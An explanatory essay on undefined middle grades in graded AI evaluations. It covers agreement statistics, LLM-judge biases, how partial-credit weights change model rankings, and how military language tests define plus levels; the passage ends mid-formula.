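# Undefined intermediate scores in graded AI capability evaluations

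## What intermediate scores are and how they can be undefined

An intermediate score is any grade between the lowest and the highest on an ordered scale. Teachers give one when an exam answer earns two marks out of four, and people who test AI systems give one when a model gets part of a task right. An ordered scale only ranks performances. A 2 is better than a 1 and a 1 is better than a 0, but the steps between them may not be equal.

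Suppose an AI agent, meaning a system that works through a task on its own with tools such as a code editor, receives a published data analysis with its data and has to reproduce the results. A grader then scores the attempt 0, 1 or 2. The evaluators have defined 0 (no usable result) and 2 (every published figure is reproduced), but not 1. If the agent recovers nine of twelve figures and misses the other three by a few percent, most graders would probably give it a 1. Some would also give a 1 to an agent that wrote sensible code which crashed at the last step, or to one that matched the headline number and left the rest undone.

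A grade's descriptor is the written statement of what a performance must show to earn that grade. An anchor is a scale point that evaluators have fixed with a descriptor or with example performances, so this scale has an anchor at each end and none in the middle. Evaluators who grade by counting also need cut scores, the lowest count that earns each grade, for example twelve matching figures for a 2 and six for a 1. The US National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines a cut score slightly more broadly, as any point at or above which people report, interpret or act on scores differently.

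The middle of such a scale can be defined. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same exercise with human analysts and defines three outcomes. A claim reproduced precisely if every statistical result matched the original. It reproduced approximately if at least one result differed but all of them fell within 15% of the original, with p-values (a standard measure of statistical evidence) no more than .05 apart. Anything else counted as not reproduced. The team defined the middle category before it looked at the results. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports that 54% of 143 papers reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. About a fifth of the papers therefore fall in the middle category, and readers can check the exact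 criteria for placing them there.

### Five ways to leave a middle grade undefined

An intermediate score is most clearly undefined when it has no descriptor. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) set out a 1–5 scale for the medical reasoning that language models write in their answers. Most of its rows have five descriptors, but a few have only three. In the row on whether an answer suits its audience, 1 means completely the wrong register, 3 means roughly the right register with some ill-chosen terms, and 5 means a precise match, while 2 and 4 are blank. Jiang and colleagues write that, before formal scoring, a study should either settle descriptors for 2 and 4 or use three grades, and that graders should not invent rules along the way. They also warn against treating scores from the three-grade and five-grade versions as equivalent.

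Other scales describe the intermediate score, but so vaguely that the description would fit almost anything short of the extremes. "Partially successful" is a typical example. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has an optional partial grade for answers that, according to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, are not entirely right but "come close". That could mean a number that is off by 1%, or a correct method that produces a wildly wrong number. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on combining the scores of several AI judges, uses a similarly vague description on its 0–4 helpfulness scale, where a 2 is "Partially helpful; mixed quality with notable omissions or minor errors".

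A middle grade may also be defined only as better than the grade below it and worse than the grade above. For rating research papers from 1 to 10, *VoirDire* has descriptors at 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. Judges may also use 2, 4, 7 and 9, placing them "between the adjacent rubric descriptions". A 7 is then better than a borderline paper that leans toward acceptance, and worse than a good paper with only minor issues. This is more informative than a blank because both neighbors are known and fairly close together. It helps less when the neighbors are further apart. On the 0–1–2 scale, "better than failure, short of success" covers practically every attempt that anyone would argue about. The plus levels of military language tests, such as the 2+ between 2 and 3, have the same kind of position on their scale.

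Averaging can produce intermediate scores that no grader chose. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce research in several sciences, breaks each task into a weighted list of requirements, scores each requirement from 0 to 1, and reports the weighted result as a "partial score". *ReplicationBench* (2025), which uses astrophysics papers, marks each numeric answer right or wrong within a set tolerance, gives credit for a task only if all its values are right, and reports an average over papers as its main result. Miske and colleagues' totals also include fractions of papers, because each claim in a paper with four claims counts as a quarter of a paper.

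An average is precisely defined as arithmetic, but it doesn't describe a particular performance. For example, a task might have three requirements: building the right model (weight 0.5), running it to completion (0.3) and checking the output (0.2). An agent that builds the right model but never runs it scores 0.5. So does an agent that builds the wrong model, runs it to completion and checks the output. Averaging over graders can cause the same problem. If one grader gives an attempt 0 and another gives it 2, the mean is 1, although neither grader thought the attempt was a partial success.

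Finally, a descriptor can be specific about what to look for and still have no stated boundary. In *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), AI agents judged the reproducibility of 112 social science papers on a scale from 1 (major findings irreproducible) to 4 (fully reproducible). A paper gets a 2 for minor inconsistencies or errors in its code that leave the major findings intact, and a 3 for minor slips in reporting. Hu and colleagues give the examples of a score-2 paper that coded missing values for gender inconsistently and a score-3 paper that rounded 3.848 to 3.85 and then to 3.9. These descriptors are good by the standards of the field, and 44 of the 112 papers have one of the two middle grades, but "minor" has no stated limit. It is unclear, for example, whether a finding is intact if correcting an error shrinks an effect by a third but leaves its direction unchanged.

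The boundary between two scores can be unclear even where a headline result depends on it. *RECITE* (2026), a benchmark on revising the entry criteria of clinical trials, grades answers from 0 to 4. A 2 means "partial correspondence with notable gaps" and a 3 means "good correspondence with minor differences". One of its reported results is the share of answers that score 3 or more, which depends on how graders distinguish notable gaps from minor differences. Human examiners face the same problem. The Thai bar examination has separate tiers for "somewhat acceptable" and "acceptable" legal reasoning, and *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) notes that the official regulation has no wording to distinguish them.

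### Where a grade begins and what it is worth

In these examples, two separate things are unclear about the middle grade: which performances belong in it (the unclear boundary), and how much it is worth when someone adds up or compares scores (the unclear value).

Inspect's criterion for a partial grade, "come close", doesn't specify how close an answer must be. The grade's value is a software default. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* lists the defaults as 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for an incorrect one, which users can change.

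An invented example shows why deciding which answers are partly right needs to be separated from deciding how much they are worth. Out of 100 questions, agent A gets 40 right, 40 partly right and 20 wrong, while agent B gets 58 right and 42 wrong. If partly right answers are worth 0.5, A leads by 60% to 58%. If they are worth 0.25, A drops to 50% and B leads. The order flips at 0.45. Even if all graders agreed on which 40 answers were partly right, the ranking would still depend on how much those answers were worth.

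If the boundary is unclear, evaluators can sharpen the descriptor, or give graders examples of performances on either side of the line and practice in applying them. This is calibration in one of the three senses in NCME's glossary, which covers procedures that bring graders to a desired level of agreement. If the value is unclear, evaluators need a reason for the number, and the reason depends on the use. A three-quarters-finished reproduction may save a researcher a week of work, or it may be worthless because the missing quarter was the point of the exercise. Evaluators can also decline to set a value. Miske and colleagues set their boundary at 15% and reported one percentage for precise matches and another for matches that were at least approximate, so they didn't have to decide what fraction of a success an approximate match was.

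In other cases, an assumption settles the value of an intermediate score. The official essay rubric reproduced in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) runs from 1 to 6, and adjacent grades are treated as equally far apart. The step from "developing mastery" (3) to "adequate mastery" (4) is therefore worth as much as the step from 5 to 6. This equal spacing is a convention, though perhaps a sensible one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the same about their own scale. They allow users to average its grades but note that this is not evidence that the grades are evenly spaced.

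### Consistency without meaning

Reliability is how consistently repeated gradings of the same performance or ability give the same result, so differences between graders reduce it. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the testing standards from the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and its partner bodies, treats variation among qualified raters and variation within a single grader as sources of measurement error. UK AISI cautions that when an AI model grades on default settings, its grades for borderline answers can change from one run to the next.

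Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score, so the same scores can be valid for one interpretation and not for another.

A grade can be highly reliable without having a definite meaning. Suppose the two graders of the reproduction task both habitually give a 1 whenever the agent's code runs without crashing. They will agree almost every time, but a reader who knows only that 1 lies between failure and success may wrongly conclude that the numbers nearly matched.

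The Thai bar examination's scale allows a mark of 1 for either a wrong answer with somewhat acceptable reasoning or a correct answer with unusable reasoning. Even if examiners always agreed on the mark, it could mean either of these quite different performances unless they also reported the tier.

*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges research suggesting that AI judges may track human ratings more closely when they work without a descriptor for each grade. The Salamandra developers wrote a descriptor for every grade anyway, because they wanted to know what each score meant. For some criteria, they found that even experts struggled to tell five levels apart, so they used a score of 0 or 1 instead.

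### Measures of agreement

Evaluators usually check reliability by having two people grade the same work independently. The table below shows invented scores for 20 attempts at the reproduction task. Each cell is the number of attempts that received that pair of grades.

| | Grader B gives 0 | Grader B gives 1 | Grader B gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A gives 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Grader A gives 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
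| Grader A gives 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Exact agreement is the share of attempts on which the two grades are identical. Here that is 14 of 20, or 70%, which just meets the rule of thumb cited in Stemler's (2004) *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*.

Adjacent agreement is the share of attempts on which the two grades differ by at most one. Here it is 100%, but this is weak evidence of agreement because nearly every pair of grades on a short scale is adjacent. Stemler remarks that with four grades a figure below 90% would be surprising. With three grades, two graders disagree by this measure only if one gives a 0 and the other a 2. A grader who gave every attempt a 1 without looking at it would therefore have perfect adjacent agreement with any colleague.

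Kappa corrects for chance agreement. Both graders gave eight 0s, four 1s and eight 2s, so if they had assigned those grades at random, they would still have matched on 36% of attempts. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (70 − 36) / (100 − 36), or 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly called "moderate", but Stemler warns that kappa shifts with how often each grade occurs, so values from different studies are hard to compare.

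Plain kappa penalizes a 0 against a 1 as much as a 0 against a 2. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. For the table, weighted kappa is 0.69 if the penalty is proportional to the distance between grades, and 0.81 if it is proportional to the square of that distance, which is also common. Both versions need numerical distances between grades, so they already assume something about the grades' relative values.

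The intraclass correlation is, roughly, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the attempts rather than from the graders. For the table it is about 0.82. Some versions count a grader's consistent harshness as error, while others ignore it as long as the ranking holds. Versions also differ in whether they describe a single grader's scores or the average of a panel, which is usually steadier. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) reports .605 for one reader's total scores and .821 for the mean of three.

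So the same 20 attempts yield 70%, 100%, 0.53, 0.69, 0.81 and 0.82, and all six figures are correct. Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*, a guide from a maker of rating-analysis software, says that no generally agreed index exists and that the choice depends on the purpose. Pass-fail decisions need graders who give the same grade, while rankings need graders who put the work in the same order, even if one is consistently stricter.

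All of these figures assume that the graders worked independently. Hu and colleagues had one author label each paper and the rest of the team check the labels until everyone agreed. This is a reasonable way to produce an answer key, but the resulting full agreement doesn't measure how often people applying the scale alone would choose the same grade.

A single agreement figure for the whole scale can also hide which scores the graders disagree on. In the table, nine attempts got a 0 from at least one grader, and seven of those got a 0 from both. For a score of 2, the graders agreed on six of ten such attempts, and for a score of 1, they agreed on one of seven.

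## Whether an undefined middle grade makes results unreliable

When nobody has defined a middle grade, it is natural to distrust any result that depends on it. The case for distrust has three premises:

1. Without a definition, graders put the boundaries of the middle grade in different places.
2. The same performance therefore gets different scores from different graders.
3. These differences carry through to the result that the evaluators report.

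If all three hold, the reported result is unreliable. The argument is only about unclear boundaries. Unclear values are a separate problem.

### Do graders draw the boundaries differently?

Graders can often infer what an undefined grade means. In the clinical reasoning rubric of Jiang and colleagues, most graders would probably give the undefined 4 to an answer with one or two ill-chosen terms, so they are unlikely to disagree much. They could disagree far more about the middle grade of the 0–1–2 reproduction scale. Graders may also have trained together or worked from the same scored examples, which can fix a boundary as firmly as a written descriptor, so evaluators who publish no definition of their middle grade may still have used one.

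To test how well people fill such gaps, survey researchers have compared rating scales labeled with words at every point with scales labeled only at the two ends. *The Impact of Verbal Labeling of Response Alternatives and Branching* (Krosnick and Berent, 1990) reports four such experiments on political attitudes. Participants placed themselves on seven-point scales, then answered the same questions again one to three months later. Reliability was the share of answers that stayed the same.

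Some participants saw labels only at 1 and 7. Others saw labels at all seven points and also answered each question in two steps, first choosing a side and then rating how strongly they held it. Survey researchers call this two-step format branching. The fourth experiment added a group that had all the labels but no branching.

| Participants | Labels at the ends only | Labels at every point | Labels at every point, plus branching |
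|---|---|---|---|
| 63 residents of Columbus, Ohio, by telephone | 38.5% | – | 61.9% |
| 494 adults from a national sample, by telephone | 44.3% | – | 56.6% |
| 77 students, by written questionnaire | 43.9% | – | 63.3% |
| About 100 students, face to face | 58.9% | 57.8% | 68.0% |

In Columbus, the improvement came from the middle of the scale. Of the answers that were a 2 or a 6 in the first interview, 62% stayed the same with full labels and branching, compared with 28% with labels only at the ends. Answers of 1 or 7, which had labels in both versions, became no more stable. This pattern fits the idea that unlabeled middle points make people answer inconsistently.

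In the fourth experiment, labels alone made no difference, so the gain seems to have come from splitting the question in two rather than from the labels. With only about 35 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a benefit of several percentage points from labels, but they are unlikely to account for the 23-point gap in Columbus. A grader could split the question in a similar way by first deciding whether the agent's code ran, and only then how many figures matched.

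Other studies of labeling have had conflicting results. MeasuringU, a user-research consultancy, reviewed 17 of them and found no clear advantage for full labels. Alwin and Krosnick (1991) reported an average reliability of .783 for fully labeled seven-point questions and .570 for partly labeled ones, but their questions came from existing surveys and can differ in more than their labels. Andrews (1984) used data from 7,706 people and found below-average data quality where every category had a label. Lewis (2019) had 546 people rate their email software on scales with either words or only numbers and found that the format had no significant effect on average ratings.

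DeCastellarnau's *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* (2017) draws on 88 publications. Most of the studies that address full labeling associate it with higher reliability, although some find the opposite. Menold's *Rating-Scale Labeling in Online Surveys* reports online experiments in which scales with numbers instead of words took people longer and were less reliable. *How Do Respondents Attend to Verbal Labels in Rating Scales?* describes two eye-tracking experiments, each with 47 people, in which full labels gave higher reliability. But people seemed less likely to look at any given label as the number of labels grew, which may be a problem for long rubrics.

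Labeling every point on a scale probably improves reliability a little on average, but the effect is too inconsistent to show that people generally can't interpret the unlabeled points between two labeled ends.

This evidence is also less relevant to grading than it looks, because Krosnick and Berent measured whether one person gives the same answer twice. Two people with different ideas of what a 5 means can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree with each other. The experiments would not detect that disagreement, which is the subject of the first premise.

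Survey labels also give much less information than descriptors. "Somewhat satisfied" names a point on the scale but doesn't define where that point begins. *Designing questionnaires*, a survey of 2,400 hospital patients, compared worded categories with a scale from 0 to 10 and found that each category matched at least four points on the numeric scale. Adding a label that broad may do little to set a boundary.

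A few of the studies in MeasuringU's review come closer to grading, because people judged someone else's performance or condition. Dickinson and Zellinger (1980) had 86 veterinary students rate their teachers on five-point scales. All the scales had frequency words at every point, from "never" to "always". Two of the three versions, called behaviorally anchored scales, also gave examples of what a teacher at a given level does, and these versions performed better. In two experiments by Wedell and colleagues (1990), students who judged 36 psychiatric case histories also did better with full labels. But Finn (1972) had people rate different types of jobs and found no significant difference in reliability. Behavioral examples plausibly help, but one study with 86 students is limited evidence.

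Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) found a more direct null result for AI graders in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B grade answers from 1 to 5, first with a descriptor for every grade and then with some removed. With descriptors only for 1 and 5, the models' grades correlated with human grades at least as well as with all five, and repeated gradings of the same answer were about as consistent. Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the need for middle descriptors "should be reconsidered".

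The models had a lot to interpolate from, including a statement of the quality to grade and a reference answer worth a 5. Consistent strictness doesn't lower correlation, so correlation is a poor test of where the boundaries between scores are. The result shows that these models could rank answers without middle descriptors, which is enough for some purposes, but not that they put the line between a 3 and a 4 where a person would.

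The first premise is therefore true of only some scales. It is most plausible when the nearest defined grades are far apart and the graders have had no contact with each other.

### Can graders agree without a definition?

Some evidence suggests that graders disagree more when they can give a middle grade. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, compared human and AI grades on the same criteria with and without a "partial" option. Macro F1, an equally weighted average of agreement on each grade, was between .72 and .76 without the option and between .53 and .57 with it.

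Part of that drop is automatic, because there are more ways to disagree when there are three grades instead of two. An average of .55 could mean .73 for each of the outer grades and about .2 for the middle one, which would be strong evidence against the middle grade, or it could mean moderate agreement on all three.

Graders can also agree by habit, without a written rule, and a single model can agree with itself in the same way. Yamauchi and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each answer five times, with and without the evaluation criteria. Its consistency, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, was .908 with the criteria and .909 without them, but removing them lowered its correlation with human grades from .666 to .591. The model still applied some standard consistently, but that standard was less like the human one. On a second set of answers, which included deliberately biased ones, removing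 the criteria also lowered consistency, from .865 to .839.

Different models can also share a bias. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences on four numerical scales, then converted all the ratings to a 1–7 scale and compared them with human ratings. Agreement among the AI judges was very high overall, but their ratings on the scale from −3 to 3 were on average 0.31 points above the human ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models probably took 0 to mean "neutral", when it was intended only as the midpoint between the least and the most toxic. The effect was smaller with longer prompts that described the points on the scale.

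Agreement among AI judges therefore doesn't show that they agree with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) supports this with a comparison of five AI judges and three human raters, partly on scales of 0, 1 and 2. On two subjective rubrics, AI judges agreed with people only 58% and 66% as well as people agreed with each other. On questions about cultural facts, where graders could check the answers, the figure was 88%. The same five judges did both kinds of grading, so the difference seems to come from what they graded.

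When graders share a habit, the second premise fails, and the scores are reliable even if their meaning is unclear. Comparing scores from two groups of graders can still mislead, because the groups may have different habits. Suppose one laboratory's graders all give a reproduction attempt a 1 if the code runs, while another's all require half the figures to match. Each laboratory could truthfully report perfect agreement among its graders. But an agent whose code always runs and never produces a correct figure would get a 1 on every task in the first laboratory and a 0 in the second.

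### Do the differences reach the reported result?

Evaluators rarely report single grades. They report averages over many tasks, and averaging removes some kinds of disagreement and leaves others untouched.

Suppose 20 of 100 tasks are borderline between a fail and a middle grade, and a middle grade earns half credit. A grader with no settled boundary might in effect toss a coin for each of the 20. This adds 5 points to the score on average, and the total typically varies by about 1.1 points in either direction by chance. With 1,000 tasks, 200 of them borderline, the chance variation is only about 0.35 points. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so the score on a large enough benchmark can be stable even if the grading is quite erratic.

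Now suppose that a strict grader fails all 20 borderline attempts and a lenient grader gives them all the middle grade. The lenient grader's score is 10 points higher, and it would still be 10 points higher with 1,000 tasks and 200 borderline attempts. Adding tasks with the same share of borderline attempts can even mislead readers, because it narrows the margin of error usually printed beside the score without reducing the difference between the graders.

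Using one grader for every model helps, but the ranking can still depend on how lenient that grader is. A lenient grader adds the most points to the models with the most borderline attempts. For example, suppose model C has 20 borderline attempts, model D has 5, and a strict grader puts D ahead by 4 points. A lenient grader who gives half a point more for each borderline attempt would add 10 points to C and 2.5 to D, which would put C ahead by 3.5.

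Whether disagreements run in one direction therefore matters a great deal, and the usual agreement figures don't show this. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an AI judge scored 135 examples on a five-level scale, and the researchers compared its scores with the combined labels of five experts. The two matched exactly on 66.7% of examples and were within one level on 98.5%, so 43 examples were off by exactly one level. If the judge was too generous on all 43, it inflated the average by about a third of a level, but if it was too generous on half and too harsh on the other half, the average hardly moved. The paper includes the full grid of paired grades, which readers need to tell these cases apart.

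AI judges seem to have consistent biases. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that each model tended to rate either too high or too low, in the same direction for both toxicity and sentiment (how positive or negative a sentence is). The bias was usually small. Averaged over all the prompts, scales and models tested, ratings deviated from human ratings by 0.11 points, or about 2% of the range of a 1–7 scale. The worst combination was off by 0.76 points. Changing only the range of numbers could move the toxicity results by up to 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the scale.

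Adding judges can reduce the effect of each judge's leaning, which adding tasks can't do. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the ratings of three different models, the deviation fell by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. The expected drop would have been about 42% if the models' leanings had been independent and centered on the human average. So most of the leaning was particular to each model and partly canceled out. Adding judges would not remove a leaning they all share, such as reading 0 as neutral.

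*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found a much larger leaning when experts and three AI judges decided whether answers satisfied the items in a rubric. The judges agreed with 89–98% of the experts' decisions that an item was not satisfied, but with only 22–49% of their decisions that it was. If experts accepted 60 items out of 100, judges like these would accept somewhere between 14 and 34. The paper suggests that experts and models interpreted partial fulfillment differently. Graders had no middle grade, so they had to mark every partly satisfied item as either satisfied or not, and it was still unclear where to draw the line.

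Whether the third premise holds depends on how graders disagree. Erratic grading may hardly affect the overall score on a large benchmark, although the grades for individual tasks remain unreliable. Consistent leniency or strictness shifts the overall score by its full amount, and it does the most harm when someone compares results scored by different graders.

### How much is a middle grade worth?

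Even perfect agreement on every grade leaves a number to choose. Call the value of a middle grade *w*, where a fail is worth 0 and a pass is worth 1. A model's score is then

S(*w*) = (passes + *w* × middle grades) / tasks.

Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks. Model A has 50 passes, 10 middle grades and 40 fails. Model B has 35 passes, 45 middle grades and 20 fails.

| Value of a middle grade (*w*) | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
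|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% | A |
| 0.25 | 52.5% | 46.25% | A |
| 3/7 (about 0.43) | 54.3% | 54.3% | Tie |
| 0.5 | 55% | 57.5% | B |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | B |

The scores tie when 50 + 10*w* = 35 + 45*w*, so *w* = 15/35, or 3/7. This value, where the order flips, is A's lead in passes divided by B's lead in middle grades. Without any mistake in grading or arithmetic, an evaluator who uses the common default of half credit would report that B is better, while one who counts only passes would report that A is better by 15 points.

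Readers who have the counts can calculate how much the choice of *w* matters without knowing its right value. At *w* = 0 the score is the pass rate, and at *w* = 1 it is the share of tasks with at least a middle grade. All other possible scores lie between these two, so the width of the range equals the share of middle grades, which is 10 points for A and 45 for B.

The same two numbers are enough to check a ranking. The formula for the score can also take the form

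S(*w*) = (1 − *w*) × S(0) + *w* × S(1),

so a model's score at any *w* is a weighted average of its scores at the two ends. Its lead over another model is the same weighted average of its leads at the two ends. If both of those leads are positive, their weighted average must be positive too. A model that is ahead at both *w* = 0 and *w* = 1 is therefore ahead at every value in between. For example, if B had 35 passes and only 20 middle grades, it would trail by 50 to 35 at one end and by 60 to 55 at the other, and no choice of *w* could put it in front.

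When a scale has several middle grades, comparing the share of answers at or above each grade can show whether a ranking depends on what those grades are worth. Suppose that on a 0–4 scale, 90%, 70%, 50% and 20% of one model's answers reach grades 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the shares for another model are 85%, 65%, 40% and 15%. The first model has the higher average score whatever the grades are worth, as long as a higher grade never earns less than a lower one.

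That condition usually holds, but not always. An agent that moves half of a company's customer records to a new database and then stops may leave the company worse off than if it had never started. The middle grade would then be worth less than a fail, and the bounds at 0 and 1 would no longer apply.

A dispute over published survey results shows how much the treatment of an undefined midpoint can change a result. Wilczkowski (2026), in *Male Choice Hypothesis*, reanalyzed answers on a five-point scale with labels only at 1 and 5. The original researchers had counted 3 as agreement. On one item, this gave 31.3% agreement among 707 respondents, though only 14.0% had chosen 4 or 5. On another, 42.4% had chosen 1 or 2, while agreement was 47.2% with the 3s included and 30.7% without them, so counting the 3s changed which side was ahead. Wilczkowski argues that midpoints are normally neutral,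 which is a reasonable default. But respondents weren't told what a 3 meant, so we can't tell from the data how many who chose it leaned toward agreement.

Describing a middle grade in words doesn't settle its value either. In *The role of response domain and scale label in the quantitative interpretation*, people assigned numbers to the worded answers common in health questionnaires. They mostly kept the answers in the expected order, but the gaps between them were uneven. "Often" also got a higher number than "quite a bit", although each was the fourth option on its own scale. A grade's position in the list is therefore a weak reason to give it half credit or any other particular fraction.

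Some evaluators deliberately choose how much a middle grade is worth. Vietnam's school-leaving examination has questions with four true-or-false statements each, and its published marking scheme gives less than proportional credit for partly correct answers. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) applies this scheme to AI models. A model that judges all four statements correctly on one question and none on the next scores 1 point, while a model that judges two correctly on each question scores only 0.5 in total, even though both judged four statements correctly.

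*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares the scoring rules of GSO and SWE-fficiency, two leaderboards for AI agents that speed up existing software. GSO gives no credit for a correct change that falls short of the reference speedup, which amounts to *w* = 0. SWE-fficiency scores each task by the ratio of the agent's speedup to the reference speedup, then combines the ratios with a harmonic mean, a type of average that very low values pull down sharply. An agent that matched the reference on 99 tasks and received the minimum ratio of 0.001 on one would score about 0.09. The bounds for S(*w*) assume an ordinary average, so they don't account for this effect.

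In other cases the choice does not matter, and evaluators can show this by recalculating the scores. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through behavioral experiments, recomputed its scores under four grading rules. The scores shifted, but the ranking of the models was the same under all four. This is a strong answer to doubts about those grades, but only for the rules and models tested.

The value of a middle grade, *w*, also determines which of its boundaries affects the total more. Moving one task from a fail to a middle grade adds *w* to the total, and moving one from a middle grade to a pass adds 1 − *w*. At half credit, a disagreement at either boundary changes the total by the same amount. At *w* = 0, only disagreements between a middle grade and a pass change the total, each by a full point.

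A pass/fail decision that rests only on the top grade doesn't require a definition of the middle grade. If a company will use an agent only when it fully reproduces at least 90% of a set of analyses, the decision doesn't depend on what a 1 is worth or how graders separate a 1 from a 0. The graders still have to agree on what earns a 2. In the reproduction example, the definition of a 2 requires every published figure to match.

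## How military language tests define and calibrate plus levels

US government agencies grade foreign-language proficiency from 0 (no proficiency) to 5 (equal to a well-educated native speaker). They use the scale of the Interagency Language Roundtable (ILR), a network of those agencies. Its whole numbers are called base levels, and between them are the plus levels, 0+ to 4+. Students at the US military's language school need a 2 to graduate from the basic course, and most Foreign Service posts with a language requirement call for a 3, according to the National Academies' *Interpreting FSI Test Scores* (2020). Someone who scores a 1+ or 2+ has therefore often just missed a requirement.

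For some years, plus levels were undefined middle grades. Herzog, in *An overview of the history of the ILR Language proficiency skill level*, dates the first descriptions of the base levels to 1968. Examiners then gradually began to award plus levels, which had full descriptions only by 1985. Brooks and Leishman (2022), in *Interagency Speaking Summits*, date plus levels to the 1970s, so examiners probably used them for about a decade before they were fully described. Herzog also reports that early ratings on the base levels were unreliable until the agencies standardized the factors that examiners had to rate.

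### What the written definitions settle

The older Interagency Language Roundtable (ILR) wording defines a plus level mainly by the base levels on either side of it. Examiners assign a plus level when a person's proficiency "substantially exceeds" one base level but falls short of some requirements of the next. Each plus level also has its own description, but the ILR calls these descriptions supplementary.

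A working group of government employees rewrote the whole set of ILR skill level descriptions between 2014 and 2021, and the Department of Defense accepted the revision in May 2022. One reason for the rewrite, according to the conference abstract *The ILR Skill Level Descriptions for the 21st Century*, was to remove unclear and outdated concepts. The revised preface keeps the old wording almost intact but adds that a performance must match the plus level's own description, and that a strong performance at the base level is not enough. A person who does everything at level 2 quickly and without mistakes, but nothing beyond it, is therefore rated 2 rather than 2+.

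The Interagency Language Roundtable describes proficiency under four aspects: functional ability (the tasks a person can accomplish), precision, range of content and fit to the social context. The same preface states that no functional abilities are specific to the plus levels, so a 2+ has to differ from a 2 in the other three aspects. The revised reading descriptions reflect this limit.

| | Level 2 | Level 2+ | Level 3 |
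|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts | Cannot sustain comprehension | Understands them, but not consistently | Understands them consistently |
| Details | Some | Some key details | Many key details |
| Complex structures | Not mentioned | Some, with difficulty | Accurate, with occasional misunderstandings |
| Drawing inferences | Generally lacks the command of the language | Not mentioned | Can do it |

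Suppose a reader gets ten long articles and follows five of them. "Not consistently" fits, and most examiners would presumably agree on a 2+ for that row of the table. If the reader follows nine, it is unclear whether that counts as consistent. If the reader follows two, "cannot sustain" and "not consistently" both fit. The summary sentence for 2+ is similarly vague: understanding "is not always complete in some formal and professional contexts". "Not always" rules out only perfection, and "some" rules out only none and perhaps all. Examiners can identify a typical 2+ reader from such wording, but it doesn't define the grade's upper or lower boundary. The 2+ description also gives no guidance on inferences, which are the clearest difference between a 2 and a 3.

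Some older plus-level descriptions were easier to judge. In the older speaking scale, a 2+ speaker is generally strong in either grammatical precision or vocabulary, but not both. An examiner can check for that pattern without deciding how frequently something must happen to count as "often".

NATO's *Language Proficiency Levels* (2016), the text behind the alliance's standardization agreement STANAG 6001, has a similar scale from 0 to 5. Its plus levels are optional and are described in an annex. A reader at level 2+ completely understands concrete, factual material on familiar subjects and understands a significant amount of more complex material. Complete comprehension is a fairly firm criterion for examiners to test, but "a significant amount" is as vague as anything in the ILR text.

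A NATO footnote also defines a plus level as "more than halfway between two base levels". *OPI Results*, a guide to oral interviews from the US military's English-language school, defines it differently, as inconsistent proficiency at the next higher base level. The same speaker can meet one definition but not another. For example, someone who succeeds at about a third of level 3 tasks shows inconsistent proficiency at level 3, which suggests a 2+, but is probably not more than halfway from level 2 to level 3.

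Countries don't have to award plus levels. Belgium has formally recorded that its testing center doesn't use them on its certificates, so someone with a Belgian 2 might receive a 2+ from another country. Zverev points out in *English Language Proficiency Assessment in the Military Context* that NATO has no common examination and that each nation builds its own test from the shared descriptions. The written scale alone therefore can't guarantee comparable grades.

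### Writing questions for each level

The Defense Language Proficiency Test 5 (DLPT5), which measures reading and listening, handles plus levels differently. The Defense Language Institute Foreign Language Center's *Defense Language Proficiency Testing System 5 Framework*, a 2009 draft with a 2007 statistical appendix, describes the method. In the multiple-choice version, the developers apply the level descriptions to passages and questions, and a computer counts correct answers, so nobody compares an examinee with the description of a 2+.

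A team of at least two speakers of the language, working with a project manager, writes at least 360 questions and assigns each one to a level, including the plus levels. Under the team's specifications, plus-level questions use different material from other questions. For example, listening passages at the plus level just below 4 last up to 140 seconds and mix "evaluative" with "projective" speech, while level 4 passages are projective and last up to 160 seconds.

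Specialists outside the team then review every assigned level. If the two groups can't agree on a passage's level, the institute drops the passage and its questions. This is an advantage over grading people directly, because an examiner can't discard a candidate who seems to fall between a 2 and a 2+.

Next comes calibration, in which the institute tries the questions on a sample of usually more than 100 people, with at least 10 at each provisional level. One person may answer 400 to 600 questions in as many as ten two-hour sessions. The institute removes questions that weaker examinees answer correctly more often than stronger ones, then estimates three numbers for each remaining question. Together they predict how likely a person of a given ability is to answer it correctly:

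P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *e*^Q / (1 + *e*^Q), where Q = 1.7*a*(θ − *b*).

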